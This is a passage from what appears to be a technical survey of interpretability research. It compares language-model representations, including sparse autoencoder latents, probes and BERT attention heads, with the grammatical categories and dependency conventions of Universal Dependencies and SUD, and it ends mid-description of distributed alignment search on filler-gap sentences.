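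A control of this kind would also strengthen the results for number. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares interventions on selected latents with interventions on random sets of active latents, using prompts built from 40 subject words and 20 distractors. It also includes prompts in which only the distractor changes number, so the correct verb stays the same.

### The singular on the verb

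The case for a privative feature is weaker for verbs. In their abstract, Solinsky and Pakhomov describe latents for producing singular verbs as less effective than those for plural verbs. In their detailed results, however, the most important mechanism involves a latent that favours singular verbs by default. Plural subjects suppress this latent, which matters more than any direct promotion of plural verbs.

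Another singular latent fires on the word after the subject. It is inactive when the subject is plural, and it inhibits a latent that promotes plural verbs. So the singular has its own latents in Pythia, at least after the noun. They might represent the singular, or they might be a default that fires unless a plural subject has appeared. A researcher could distinguish the two by checking whether the latents also fire after phrases without a noun, such as "quickly and", where a default would fire but a latent for singular subjects should not.

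The prompts contain only third-person subjects, so the meaning of the plural verb latents is uncertain too. Since "know" follows "I" as well as "they", these latents may represent every subject that does not take "knows". Testing them after "I" would show whether "plural" is the right description.

### How sparsity can hide the singular

Suppose a model represents both singular and plural. Let d be the direction for the meaning of "dog", s the direction for singular and p the direction for plural. The activation is then d + s at "dog" and d + p at "dogs". A dictionary with one latent for each direction would need two active latents at every noun, one for the word and one for its number.

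The dictionary can do better by building the singular into the latent for the word. If that latent has the direction d + s and a plural latent has the direction p − s, the reconstruction is still perfect:

- "dog": d + s
- "dogs": (d + s) + (p − s) = d + p

No latent for the singular remains, although the model represents it at every singular noun.

Suppose 70% of nouns are singular. If a dictionary has separate latents for singular and plural, one of them activates on every noun. The average is 0.3 activations per noun with only a plural latent and 0.7 with only a singular latent. The sparsest dictionary therefore leaves the more common value unmarked, regardless of how the model represents number.

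Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders that limit how many latents can be active and have no L1 penalty. The argument still applies, because every latent not needed for grammatical number is available to reconstruct something else. An L1 penalty grows with how strongly latents fire, so with one, the saving would also depend on the lengths of the directions.

Latents are also meant to be zero or positive, so a single latent can't easily represent singular as −1 and plural as +1. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite this restriction as a reason to interpret low values on singular nouns as the absence of a mark, but they note that negative values occur fairly often in practice. A latent that was consistently negative on singular nouns and positive on plural ones would represent number as a binary feature by itself.

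Their interventions do not remove the difficulty. Switching off the plural latent at "dogs" subtracts p − s from d + p and leaves d + s. This replaces the plural with the singular, so the model would produce a singular verb even if its number feature were binary.

The unequal strengths in the table are more informative. For each pair, the two swaps change the activation by the same amount in opposite directions, so the sparsity rule cannot by itself explain why one has a larger effect. For verbs after a relative clause, the strengths of Pythia's eight plural embedding latents add up to 3.60 for making plural sentences singular and 0.79 for the reverse. Removing one of several plural signals therefore has a much larger effect than adding one. We would expect this if Pythia produced a plural verb only when the plural signal was strong, although part of the imbalance may come from the scoring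 formula. Llama's main latent shows the opposite pattern in all three kinds of sentence, so the evidence does not support a general rule about language models.

### Evidence without a dictionary

Some evidence from older networks doesn't depend on autoencoders. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) measured how much each word in a sentence contributed to the choice of verb. Support for plural verbs came mainly from plural subjects, whereas singular verbs also received strong support from words with no grammatical number. The network defaulted to the singular and needed evidence from the subject to predict the plural.

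Such a default is compatible with a binary feature. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) found separate units for singular and plural subjects in an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers. The units are single neurons, so no autoencoder could have created or hidden them. At least one network therefore stores the singular explicitly.

Pythia's mistakes also show an asymmetry between singular and plural, which is visible in the model's output without a sparse dictionary. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that a plural main subject interferes more with a singular verb inside a relative clause, as in "The lawyers that the minister…", than a singular main subject does with a plural verb. They explain the effect with a latent that promotes plural verbs. This latent spreads from a plural main subject to every word of the relative clause, and removing it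 just before the inner verb eliminated much of the interference. The interference resembles the errors that people make. The asymmetry fits a privative feature, but also a binary one with a stronger signal for the plural.

A more direct test would be to leave the language model unchanged and retrain the autoencoder on text in which 70% of the nouns are plural. If the new dictionary had a latent for singular nouns and none for plural ones, the asymmetry would come from the autoencoder. If it still had only plural latents, the privative analysis would gain considerable support.

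Another test is to subtract the average activation for singular nouns from the average for plural nouns, which gives a direction for number. If the feature is privative, singular nouns should have about the same value along this direction as words without number. If it is binary, singular and plural nouns should lie on opposite sides of those words. The comparison is imperfect because words without number differ from nouns in other ways. Neurons could serve as a check, since they are not subject to a sparsity constraint. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used interventions on neurons to trace agreement through the training of Pythia models.

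There is good evidence that some networks treat the singular as the default when they choose a verb. We don't yet know whether they also lack a representation of number for singular nouns, and UD's two values could still describe nouns in Pythia fairly well.

### What agreement latents respond to

Number agreement also tests whether a category extends across constructions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced the latents that Pythia-70M uses for agreement in four kinds of sentence. Solinsky and Pakhomov later reused three of the four sentence sets. Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders with an L1 penalty, so the sparsity argument applies to their latents too.

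They measured a latent's importance by its indirect effect on the choice of verb. If m(x) is the difference in log probability between "are" and "is" after the input x, then

IE = m(x, with latent a set to its value in x′) − m(x)

Here x might be "The teacher" and x′ "The teachers". A large IE means that the change in the latent's value moves the model towards the plural verb. Calculating the IE separately for every latent would take too long, so it was estimated from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes.

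When a relative clause separates subject and verb, some latents detect the number of the subject. Others detect the beginning of the clause, and attention then carries the number to the last word before the verb, where a third group of latents promotes a singular or plural verb. This third group fires on anything that predicts a particular verb form, including words that are neither singular nor plural. These latents match no UD label, because UD labels the words in a sentence, not the form the model predicts for the next word.

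The circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its latents with the circuit for relative clauses. Many of the shared latents detect both prepositions and the start of a relative clause. UD labels the two differently, so these latents seem to merge separate categories. They might be better described as detecting the start of something that modifies the noun, which is useful to a model that must retain information about the subject until the verb.

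This amount of sharing fits general categories or a network of related constructions better than wholly separate ones. Marks and colleagues found less overlap with simple sentences and with agreement inside a relative clause, as a usage-based linguist would expect. But agreement in those sentences also requires a simpler mechanism, because the subject is next to the verb.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the same noun latents affected the verb in all their sets of sentences. That result is weaker evidence for a general plural category than it seems. The embedding of "dogs" is the same in every sentence, and so is the output of the first multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each word separately. Only latents after these points can vary with the construction, and one of them promotes plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb.

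The circuits are also incomplete. The one that Marks and colleagues annotated for relative clauses has 86 parts and reproduces 21% of the model's performance, relative to a baseline without information about the particular sentence. Larger circuits do better, and fewer than 100 parts explain most of the performance if the count starts at the third layer and includes the autoencoders' reconstruction errors. Using neurons instead of latents, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. However, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* cites more recent work in which circuits made of neuron activations were as sparse as those made of latents, so a small circuit is not a reason to prefer latents as the units of grammar.

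Marks and colleagues may also have missed some latents because they used gradients to estimate each latent's effect. When Solinsky and Pakhomov ran a gradient-based search on sentences where the verb is inside the relative clause, they found one of Pythia's plural noun latents but missed two others that full interventions later showed had strong effects. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate approximation that averages gradients over ten steps, but a latent's absence from their circuits is still weaker evidence than its presence.

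### Shared latents in 23 languages

UD uses the label Number=Plur in every language that marks plurals. Croft would object that grammatical categories belong to particular languages, so a shared label doesn't mean a shared category. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared latents in two models: Llama-3-8B, trained on text that is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages.

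They used UD treebanks for those 23 languages, which include Arabic, Chinese, Turkish, Hindi and Japanese. For each language and each grammatical feature, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe on middle-layer activations summed over all the words in a sentence. They also trained one autoencoder for each model on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. For each probe, they selected the 32 autoencoder latents that influenced it most.

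The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents in the combined lists. For two lists of 32, an overlap of 50% means about 21 latents appear in both. Overlap was greater for grammatical features that occur in many languages, such as number. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

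Chance is a weak baseline for overlap, because two random lists of 32 from a dictionary of 32,768 latents would share almost nothing. Brinkmann and colleagues also compared lists for different grammatical properties and found an average overlap of 13.9%. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%, which they attribute to words that express both, such as French *il* ("he"). Some of the overlap between languages may also come from latents that are useful for several properties.

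Brinkmann and colleagues called a latent multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. When they switched off all the multilingual latents, the accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61% on average, close to chance. Switching off only the most multilingual quarter reduced it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small set of widely shared latents.

They then tested whether these latents affect what the model writes. While it translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set one latent to a multiple of its highest normal value. This often changed a singular to a plural or a present tense to a past tense, usually without affecting other grammatical properties. For some properties, changing one latent was not enough. They had to tune the value for each language and property, and some outputs became nonsense. Some latents that strongly affected the probes had little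 effect on the translations.

### English, meaning and the labels

The two models had similar amounts of overlap, although Aya's training text was far more balanced. This is evidence against the idea that sharing arises only when a model learns other languages through English. English may still be part of the explanation, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained both autoencoders on mostly English text. A latent for a category peculiar to Turkish would rarely help reconstruct activations from such text, so the dictionary may lack one. The autoencoder for Llama also preserved the model's predictions better in English than in Turkish or Chinese. Brinkmann and colleagues think the shared concepts probably lean towards English. Training the autoencoders on equal amounts of text from all 23 languages would show how many language-specific latents the present dictionaries lack.

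UD's labels may also have contributed, since a probe for Number=Plur learns whatever distinguishes sentences with this label, whether or not the languages use plurals in the same way. Summing the activations creates another risk, because longer sentences have larger sums and are more likely to contain a plural, so latents that track sentence length could help the probes in every language. Averaging the activations or matching the sentences for length would address this.

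Even latents that are truly shared across languages may represent meaning instead of grammar. Most languages have a way to say that there is more than one of something, and a latent for "more than one" would help in all of them. Croft could accept such a latent, because he denies only that the grammatical categories are the same. The plural verb latent that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia could also represent either meaning or grammar. It favours French *sont*, Portuguese *são* and Italian *hanno*, which are all plural verbs but are also translations of "are" and "have", the two English verbs it favours most. French *parlent* ("they speak") would be a better test, because it is plural but translates neither verb.

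In Turkish, a noun stays singular after a numeral even when it refers to more than one thing, so "two books" is *iki kitap*, literally "two book". A latent for the meaning "more than one" should fire on both phrases, while a latent for the grammatical plural should fire only on the English one. Gender offers a similar test. The word for "spoon" is masculine in German (*Löffel*) and feminine in French (*cuillère*). If a latent for masculine gender fired on *Löffel* but not on *cuillère*, and also followed grammatical gender for many other object words, it could not be tracking meaning alone. This would be good evidence that the model applies one grammatical category to both languages.

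## Dependency trees and the choice of heads

A dependency tree links pairs of words, and each link runs from a head to its dependent. In "the dog", UD makes "dog" the head and "the" its dependent, whereas linguists who follow a 1987 proposal by Abney make "the" the head. Both analyses link the same two words, but a model that had learned Abney's analysis perfectly would still get this link wrong when scored against UD. Researchers therefore need to know how much of a mismatch comes from such conventions before they blame the model.

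### Trees learned without a treebank

The problem is older than neural language models. *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (Klein and Manning, 2004) presented a program that learns dependency trees from sentences without example trees. Its input is the sequence of word classes in each sentence, such as "determiner, noun, verb" for "the dog barked".

The program assumes that each head produces its dependents on one side, stops, and then does the same on the other side. For a head h, the probability of everything on one side is

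P(side) = P_stop × ∏ₐ (1 − P_stop) × P_choose(a | h, side) × P(a)

The product runs over the dependents a, and P(a) is the probability of everything below a. P_stop depends on the head, the side, and whether the head already has a dependent on that side, so the program can learn that a verb usually takes one subject and then stops. Training starts from a guess that favours links between nearby words, then repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make the sentences more likely.

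Klein and Manning tested the program on 7,422 newspaper sentences of up to ten words from the Penn Treebank. It chose the same head as the treebank for 43.2% of words, compared with 33.6% for a simple rule that links neighbouring words. Ignoring the direction of the links raised the program's score to 63.7%. The most common disagreement was that the program made determiners the heads of noun phrases. When Klein and Manning changed the treebank's rule to do the same, the scores rose to 55.7% with direction and 67.9% without it, although the program's trees had not changed.

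Klein and Manning point out that a good deal of linguistic research supports the program's choice of determiners as heads. But the program's agreement with Abney is weak evidence that he is right. The program also chose determiners in German, but in Chinese it differed from the treebank mainly by making subjects, not verbs, the heads of sentences, and Klein and Manning cite no theory that supports this. The method may therefore be systematic without being a reliable guide to heads.

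### Scores that allow a reversed link

*Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation* (Schwartz, Abend and colleagues, 2011) measured how much such conventions matter. It used a replication of Klein and Manning's program and two later programs based on it, one by Cohen and Smith and one by Spitkovsky and colleagues. Each program has a few thousand parameters. Changing at most 18 of them by hand reversed the programs' most common disagreements with the treebank and raised their scores by 9.3 to 15.1 points.

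All the changes affected structures where linguists disagree about which word is the head: "John and Mary", "in the house", "can eat", "to eat" and "John Doe". In the main part of the Penn Treebank, 42.9% of words belong to at least one such structure.

Ignoring the direction of links does not solve the problem, because reversing one link also changes which word connects the phrase to the rest of the sentence. If "the" is the head of "the dog" in "the dog barked", then "the" and not "dog" must attach to "barked". Schwartz and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called Neutral Edge Direction (NED). It accepts a word's predicted head if, in the treebank, the predicted head is the word's head, its dependent or the head of its head.

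| Word | Head in the treebank | Head in the learned tree | With direction | Without direction | NED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | dog | barked | wrong | wrong | right |
| dog | barked | the | wrong | right | right |
| barked | none (root) | none (root) | right | right | right |

Changing one convention thus makes two of the three words count as wrong under the usual score, one if direction is ignored, and none under NED. The next table shows the three programs' scores on sentences of all lengths, before and after the manual changes.

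| Program | With direction | Without direction | NED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Manning (replication) | 34.6 → 43.9 | 52.9 → 54.2 | 66.6 → 63.0 |
| Cohen and Smith | 39.9 → 54.6 | 49.2 → 56.9 | 62.6 → 66.8 |
| Spitkovsky and colleagues | 41.6 → 54.3 | 55.9 → 59.4 | 67.8 → 66.8 |

Under NED most of the improvement disappears, and two of the programs do slightly worse after the changes. Schwartz and colleagues also compared two sets of trees that researchers had derived from the same treebank by different rules and used as the correct answers. The two sets agreed on the heads of only 85.6% of words, or 95.3% under NED. A program that reproduced one set perfectly would have been marked wrong on about one word in seven when scored against the other.

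NED counts "big" as a correct head of "big house", which hardly any linguist would defend, so Schwartz and colleagues recommend reporting NED alongside the usual score. NED also doesn't cover every disputed analysis of three-word structures such as "John and Mary".

It is not entirely neutral either. Schwartz and colleagues trained versions of the three programs on annotated trees, once with the treebank's heads for the disputed structures and once with the heads each program had chosen itself. Two programs learned their own heads more easily, and the third learned the treebank's more easily. NED had favoured the same option in each case. A program's preference for certain heads may therefore reflect its assumptions about how sentences arise rather than a fact about English.

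### A copula sentence under two schemes

Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) is an alternative to UD that researchers can derive automatically from UD treebanks. UD links content words directly where possible, because these links tend to be similar across languages. SUD gives more importance to function words, such as prepositions and auxiliaries, which show how languages differ on the surface.

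The difference is easy to see in a sentence with a copula, a verb like "is" that connects a subject to a description of it.

| "The cat is an animal" | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | cat | cat |
| cat | animal | is |
| is | animal | none (root) |
| an | animal | animal |
| animal | none (root) | is |

In UD, the root of "the cat is an animal" is "animal", with "cat" as its subject and "is" as a minor dependent. The advantage is that the tree hardly changes in a language that leaves out the verb. In SUD, the root is "is", just as "chased" would be the root of "the cat chased an animal", so all English sentences with a finite verb have the same basic shape.

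The schemes agree on the heads of only two of the five words, although they share three of the four links if we ignore direction. A model that followed SUD exactly would score 40% against UD. Even NED would count "cat" as an error, because "is" is neither above nor below "cat" in the UD tree.

### Which scheme fits BERT?

In 2020, several groups compared schemes like these with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. These studies are now dated, because BERT is small by current standards and today's chat models work from left to right, but they still offer the closest comparison between a model's internal structure and competing choices of head.

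*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) tested both schemes in 13 languages: Arabic, Basque, Chinese, English, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Swedish and Turkish. It used one multilingual BERT model and a separate ELMo model for each language.

Their method was the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning had introduced a year earlier. The probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree:

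‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

In the copula sentence, "cat" and "is" are two links apart in UD but one link apart in SUD. Kulmizev and colleagues trained a probe for each scheme to estimate such distances. To determine the direction of the links, they trained a second kind of probe that estimates how far each word is from the root.

Both models fitted UD better on average. With a weighted average of BERT's layers, the UD probe scored 4 percentage points higher than the SUD probe. In Italian and Japanese the difference was 10 points or more. SUD fitted somewhat better in Basque, and neither scheme was clearly better in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

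This may have more to do with the shape of the trees than with their heads. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", the longest path down from the root has two links in UD, from "chased" to "room" to "the". In SUD it has four, from "has" to "chased" to "from" to "room" to "the". English trees are 3.48 links high on average in UD and 5.11 in SUD. Across the 13 languages, the extra height of SUD's trees correlated with UD's advantage at 0.82. Basque, Finnish and Turkish express much of their grammar through word endings rather than separate function words, so their trees have similar heights in the two schemes.

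SUD is not harder to learn in general. Full parsers that Kulmizev and colleagues trained on top of BERT found the correct head for 89.9% of words in UD and 89.6% in SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. UD's advantage appears only with the simpler probe, which may just handle flat trees better. A third scheme, with trees as flat as UD's but with arbitrary heads, would help test this. If the probe recovered those trees nearly as well as UD's, we could learn little about BERT from the probe's better results on UD.

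### Attention heads that cover part of a relation, or several

Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, looked at attention, the mechanism that copies information between words. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel and have nothing to do with the heads of phrases. For every word, an attention head spreads a set of weights over all the words in the sentence. Limisiewicz and colleagues checked how often the largest weight fell on the other end of a UD link:

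accuracy = |{(i, j) ∈ E : j = argmax A[i]}| / |E|

E is the set of links with a given label, such as object, and A[i] is the list of weights for word i. They measured each relation from dependent to head and from head to dependent. A positional baseline always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation.

Some attention heads matched a UD relation well. One linked determiners to their nouns with 95.2% accuracy, against a baseline of 56.5%, and another linked objects to their verbs with 84.9% accuracy, against 39.2%. But often an attention head covered only part of a relation. For adjectives, one linked them to nouns at most two positions away, and another to nouns farther away, as in "a stable, green economy". The object relation was split in a similar way.

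These splits do not count against UD's categories. No theory of grammar has separate relations for nearby and distant adjectives, and the division probably reflects how attention handles distance. When Limisiewicz and colleagues averaged up to four attention heads for each relation, accuracy in finding a verb's subject rose from 62.7% to 76.0%.

They also found that some attention heads combine relations that UD separates. In multilingual BERT, the same attention heads led from adjectives, determiners and auxiliaries to the words they depend on, in every language tested except Japanese. UD gives each of the three its own relation, and attaches auxiliaries to verbs and the other two to nouns. These attention heads seem to find the main word of a phrase, whatever its class. Objects also shared at least one attention head with modifiers of nouns in all the languages.

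This method can hardly impose the treebank's categories on the model. A structural probe has thousands of adjustable numbers, whereas Limisiewicz and colleagues only chose which attention heads to use, making at most 96 choices. For most relations, twenty annotated sentences were almost enough to make those choices. The complete trees were still far from UD's. They gave 52.0% of words the correct syntactic head, compared with 35.5% for the better of two simple branching rules.

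### Changing UD to suit the model

After looking at BERT's attention weights, Limisiewicz and colleagues changed three of UD's conventions. They made the copula the root of its sentence. They treated "there" in "there is a spoon" as a subject, whereas UD gives such words, called expletives, their own relation. In "apples, oranges and pears", they attached "pears" to "oranges", while UD attaches both later nouns to "apples". They then used the changed trees to choose attention heads and to score them.

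| English BERT | Original UD | Changed UD |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects, from verb or other predicate to subject | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Subjects, from subject to predicate | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| Subjects, positional baseline | 24.6% | 45.8% |
| Coordination, from head to dependent | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| Clausal subjects, from dependent to head | 58.6% | 24.1% |
| Average over non-clausal relations | 73.4% | 74.1% |
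| Average over clausal relations | 41.0% | 38.3% |

The 5.9-point gain for subjects is less impressive because the baseline rose by 21.2 points, which cut BERT's lead from 45.5 points to 30.2. Changing the convention made subjects easier to find from position alone. In "the cat is an animal", for example, the subject is three words from its head in UD but next to it in the changed version.

Accuracy for clausal subjects, as in "what she said is true", fell by more than half. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 29, so this fall involves few sentences. Even so, it does not support the idea that the changed scheme is closer to BERT's grammar in general.

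Limisiewicz and colleagues note that BERT's attention resembles SUD in its treatment of copulas and coordination. Kulmizev and colleagues found that BERT's activations fit UD better overall. These results are compatible because the overall score depends heavily on other structures, such as prepositional phrases. But they also show that the better-fitting scheme can depend on whether a researcher examines attention or activations.

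### Clusters of relations in 11 languages

A treebank also has to decide which links deserve the same label. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, looked for labels in the activations without teaching a probe any. They trained structural probes on UD trees in 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian, but gave the probes only the distances between words. They then represented each link by the difference between its two words:

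v = B(h_head − h_dependent)

They drew these differences as points on a two-dimensional map and coloured them by UD label. The points formed clusters that largely matched the labels, and links with the same label in different languages usually fell into the same cluster. Subjects and objects were separate, as in UD, and so were expletives such as "it" in "it is cold". The disagreements were these:

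| Links | UD's labels | Clusters in multilingual BERT | Kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives modifying nouns | one label | one cluster for adjectives before the noun, another for those after it | split |
| Determiners | one label | separate clusters for definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives; definite articles that open a sentence are also separate | split |
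| "Not" and similar words | same label as other adverbs | a cluster of their own | split |
| Direct and indirect objects | two labels | one cluster | merger |
| Oblique modifiers, such as "from the room" | one label | mostly with subjects near the start of a sentence, with objects elsewhere | cross-cut |
| "Who" in "the man who is hungry" and "that" in "I know that she saw me" | subject and clause marker | together, apart from most other subjects and clause markers | cross-cut |

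Some of these clusters correspond to distinctions that linguists already make. The first version of UD had a separate label for negation, which the second version dropped. Other clusters depend on word order, which UD deliberately ignores.

Multilingual BERT represents adjectives before and after the noun similarly enough for one probe to link both kinds to their nouns, even though they form separate clusters. Chi and colleagues trained probes on languages where nearly all adjectives come before the noun and tested them on French, which has both orders. The probes found the link between adjective and noun for 86.2% of adjectives after the noun and 84.3% of those before it.

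The evidence for the clusters is visual. Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters agree with UD, and they saw no clear pattern when they drew the map with a simpler method. An untrained copy of the model had much less coherent clusters, mostly for single words such as "for", so the clusters depend at least partly on training. Chi and colleagues do not claim that BERT uses these distinctions.

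The method also cannot test UD's choice of heads. Each point represents a pair of words that UD links, so the map has a point for "cat" and "animal" but none for "cat" and "is". If BERT's strongest link were between "cat" and "is", the map would not show it.

### When refitting is discovery

As with the labels for "my", changing the scheme after looking at the model proves little by itself. Allowing either head in each of the five disputed structures that Schwartz and colleagues examined gives 2⁵, or 32, possible schemes. The best of these will always score at least as high as the original, even for a model whose trees are partly random.

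A change to the treebank's annotation is more credible if linguists proposed it for other reasons before anyone looked at the model. Abney's analysis of determiners and a separate label for negation both meet this condition. Making the copula the root also has independent support from SUD, which does the same, but Limisiewicz and colleagues chose their particular set of changes after examining BERT.

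The change should also improve results that were not used to choose it. Researchers could select attention heads that link subjects to verbs, using only sentences with ordinary verbs, such as "the cat chased the mouse", where UD and SUD agree on the subject's head. They could then test whether the same attention heads link "cat" to "is" or to "animal" in copula sentences such as "the cat is an animal". The selection would not use any copula annotations, so the result could count against either scheme.

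A test would have to control for position, because "is" normally comes right after the subject, just as "chased" does. In the question "Is the cat an animal?", "is" and "animal" are both two words from "cat", though on opposite sides. If the attention heads attended from the subject to "is" in questions as well as statements, and did so in models other than BERT, that would be a reason to prefer SUD's analysis as a description of these models.

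A model might also have no consistent preference. Every scheme discussed so far assumes that each word except the root has exactly one head, but predicting words does not require this. "Is" has to agree with "cat", and "animal" has to make sense as a description of "cat", so both links are useful to a model. If it represented both equally strongly, UD and SUD would each include only one of them, and the mismatch would come from the one-head assumption that both schemes share.

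### Newer models and the missing dictionaries

More recent work has extended structural probes to decoders, the left-to-right models behind current chat systems. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a probe for dependency trees in Llama-3-8B, trained on an English UD treebank. The probe was meant to find structure in garbled text, and the study takes UD's choice of heads for granted.

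In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) asked why probes recover some relations better than others. They tested BERT, two newer models of the same type, and the decoders GPT-2 and GPT-J. Their trees came from the Penn Treebank and used 42 relations from the Stanford scheme, an older relative of UD. In BERT, the probe did best on relations with a small, fixed set of words, such as the auxiliary in a passive ("was" in "was seen"). It did worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". These two relations are about equally common, so frequency does not explain the difference.

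Two other properties explain much of it. One is the distance between the linked words. The other is the variety of the heads, which Vigneaux and colleagues measured with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of a relation's links that have the word x as head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. For a relation with two equally frequent heads, H is 1 if their similarity is 0 and about 0.15 if it is 0.8. In BERT, an increase of 1 in H went with a score about 8 percentage points lower. Together with the average distance and its spread, H accounted for 74% of the variation between relations, and the pattern was similar in the other models.

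Vigneaux and colleagues see the difficulty of finding relations with varied heads as a limit on abstraction in language models, because a fully abstract relation should be equally easy to find whatever words it connects. A usage-based linguist would expect this difficulty, because generalisation by similarity should work best among similar words. But a probe that applies one matrix to every word might struggle with varied heads even if the model represented the relation perfectly. Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the models use the structure their probes detect.

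None of these studies used a sparse autoencoder. Zhang and McCoy came closest, with latents for pairings such as "actor" and subject, but those pairings do not specify which verb the actor is the subject of. Published comparisons of dictionary latents with dependency relations are hard to find, as are comparisons that score the same latents against both UD and SUD. We therefore don't know whether the splits and mergers in BERT's attention also occur in the dictionaries of current models.

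Such a comparison is harder for relations than for word classes, because a latent fires at one word and a relation connects two. In a decoder, the link also cannot appear until the model has processed the second word. In "the cat is an animal", a decoder can connect "is" to its subject before it reaches "animal". A latent that fired at "is" to mark a verb with a subject would seem to favour SUD, but we might find one even if the model later treated "animal" as the head.

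The noun at the end of the sentence provides a better test. In UD, the subject "cat" attaches to "animal" in "the cat is an animal" but to "chased" in "the cat chased an animal". In SUD, it attaches to "animal" in neither sentence. A researcher could find latents that fire on ordinary verbs with a subject, such as "chased", and check whether they also fire on "animal" in the first sentence but not the second. If they did so across many nouns and verbs, the dictionary would support UD's analysis of the copula.

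## Questions, relative clauses and other filler-gap sentences

In "Who did the man like?", "who" is the object of "like", although it comes at the start of the sentence and English objects normally follow the verb. Linguists call a displaced phrase like "who" the filler and the empty place after "like" the gap. Several kinds of English sentence contain both (an underscore marks the gap):

- a question: "Who did the man like _?"
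- a relative clause: "the boy who the man liked _"
- a cleft, which singles out one part of a sentence: "It was the boy that the man liked _."
- topicalisation, which puts the topic at the front: "The boy, the man liked _."

"Did the man like?" is ungrammatical because it has a gap but no filler, and "Who did the man like him?" is ungrammatical because it has a filler but no gap. The filler and the gap can be several clauses apart, as in "the book which you pretended to think _ was boring".

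In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) note that many theories of grammar, including Chomsky's, explain all these sentences with one abstract mechanism. If grammar consisted of wholly separate constructions, each type of sentence would need its own mechanism. Filler-gap sentences are therefore a direct test of whether a model's representations are specific to individual constructions.

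### How UD labels filler-gap sentences

UD's basic trees contain only the words of the sentence, so they don't mark gaps. The filler gets the relation it would have in its usual place. De Marneffe and colleagues explain that a relative pronoun attaches to its clause as subject, object or oblique modifier, depending on its function there. "Who" is therefore the object of "liked" in "the boy who the man liked", just as "him" is in "the man liked him".

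The clause's label depends on what it attaches to. According to Universal Dependencies' *acl:relcl* guideline for English, a relative clause that modifies a noun is acl:relcl, while the one in a cleft is advcl:relcl because it modifies a whole clause. The embedded question in "I know who the man liked" is a clausal complement (ccomp), as is the clause in "I know that she left". Topicalisation has no label of its own, so a topicalised object is labelled as an ordinary object. Universal Dependencies' *dislocated* guideline reserves the dislocated label for phrases with no core role in the clause, such as the fronted "Peter" in "Peter, I don't like him".

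UD's enhanced layer adds links that a tree cannot contain. In "the book which you bought", it makes "book" the object of "bought" and links "which" to "book" with the label ref. These links show where the filler belongs, but they still don't label filler-gap sentences as a class.

A latent that fired on the verb of every filler-gap clause would not distinguish UD's clause labels acl:relcl and advcl:relcl. It would also fire in only some ccomp clauses, such as the one in "I know who the man liked" but not the one in "I know that she left".

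### Seven sentence types

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models use a shared representation for seven types of filler-gap sentence. They studied Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and got similar results for all three. The figures below are for the smallest model.

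For each type, they generated pairs of sentence openings. One has a filler, so no object should follow the verb, while the other has no filler, so the verb needs an object. The last column of the table shows how often they found each type in a UD treebank of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

| Sentence type | With a filler → next word | Without a filler → next word | UD's label for the clause | Number found |
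|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked → full stop | I know that the man liked → him | ccomp | 308 (both kinds of embedded question) |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked → full stop | I wonder if the man liked → him | ccomp | included above |
| Direct question | Who did the man like → question mark | Did the man like → him | none (main clause) | 82 |
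| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him | acl:relcl | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → full stop | It was clear that the man liked → the boy | advcl:relcl | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it | acl:relcl | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked → full stop | Actually, the man liked → the boy | none (main clause) | 6 |

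They also used two controls. The first was number agreement, where "The boy that the man liked" takes "is" and "The boys that the man liked" takes "are". The second compared verbs like "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs like "liked", which need an object.

### Distributed alignment search

Boguraev and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for one direction in a model's activations that carries the contrast between the two openings. It has four steps:

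1. Run the model on both openings and record the activation at one layer and one word position. Call it b for the opening to edit (the base) and s for the other opening (the source).
2. Choose a direction a of length 1 and replace b with

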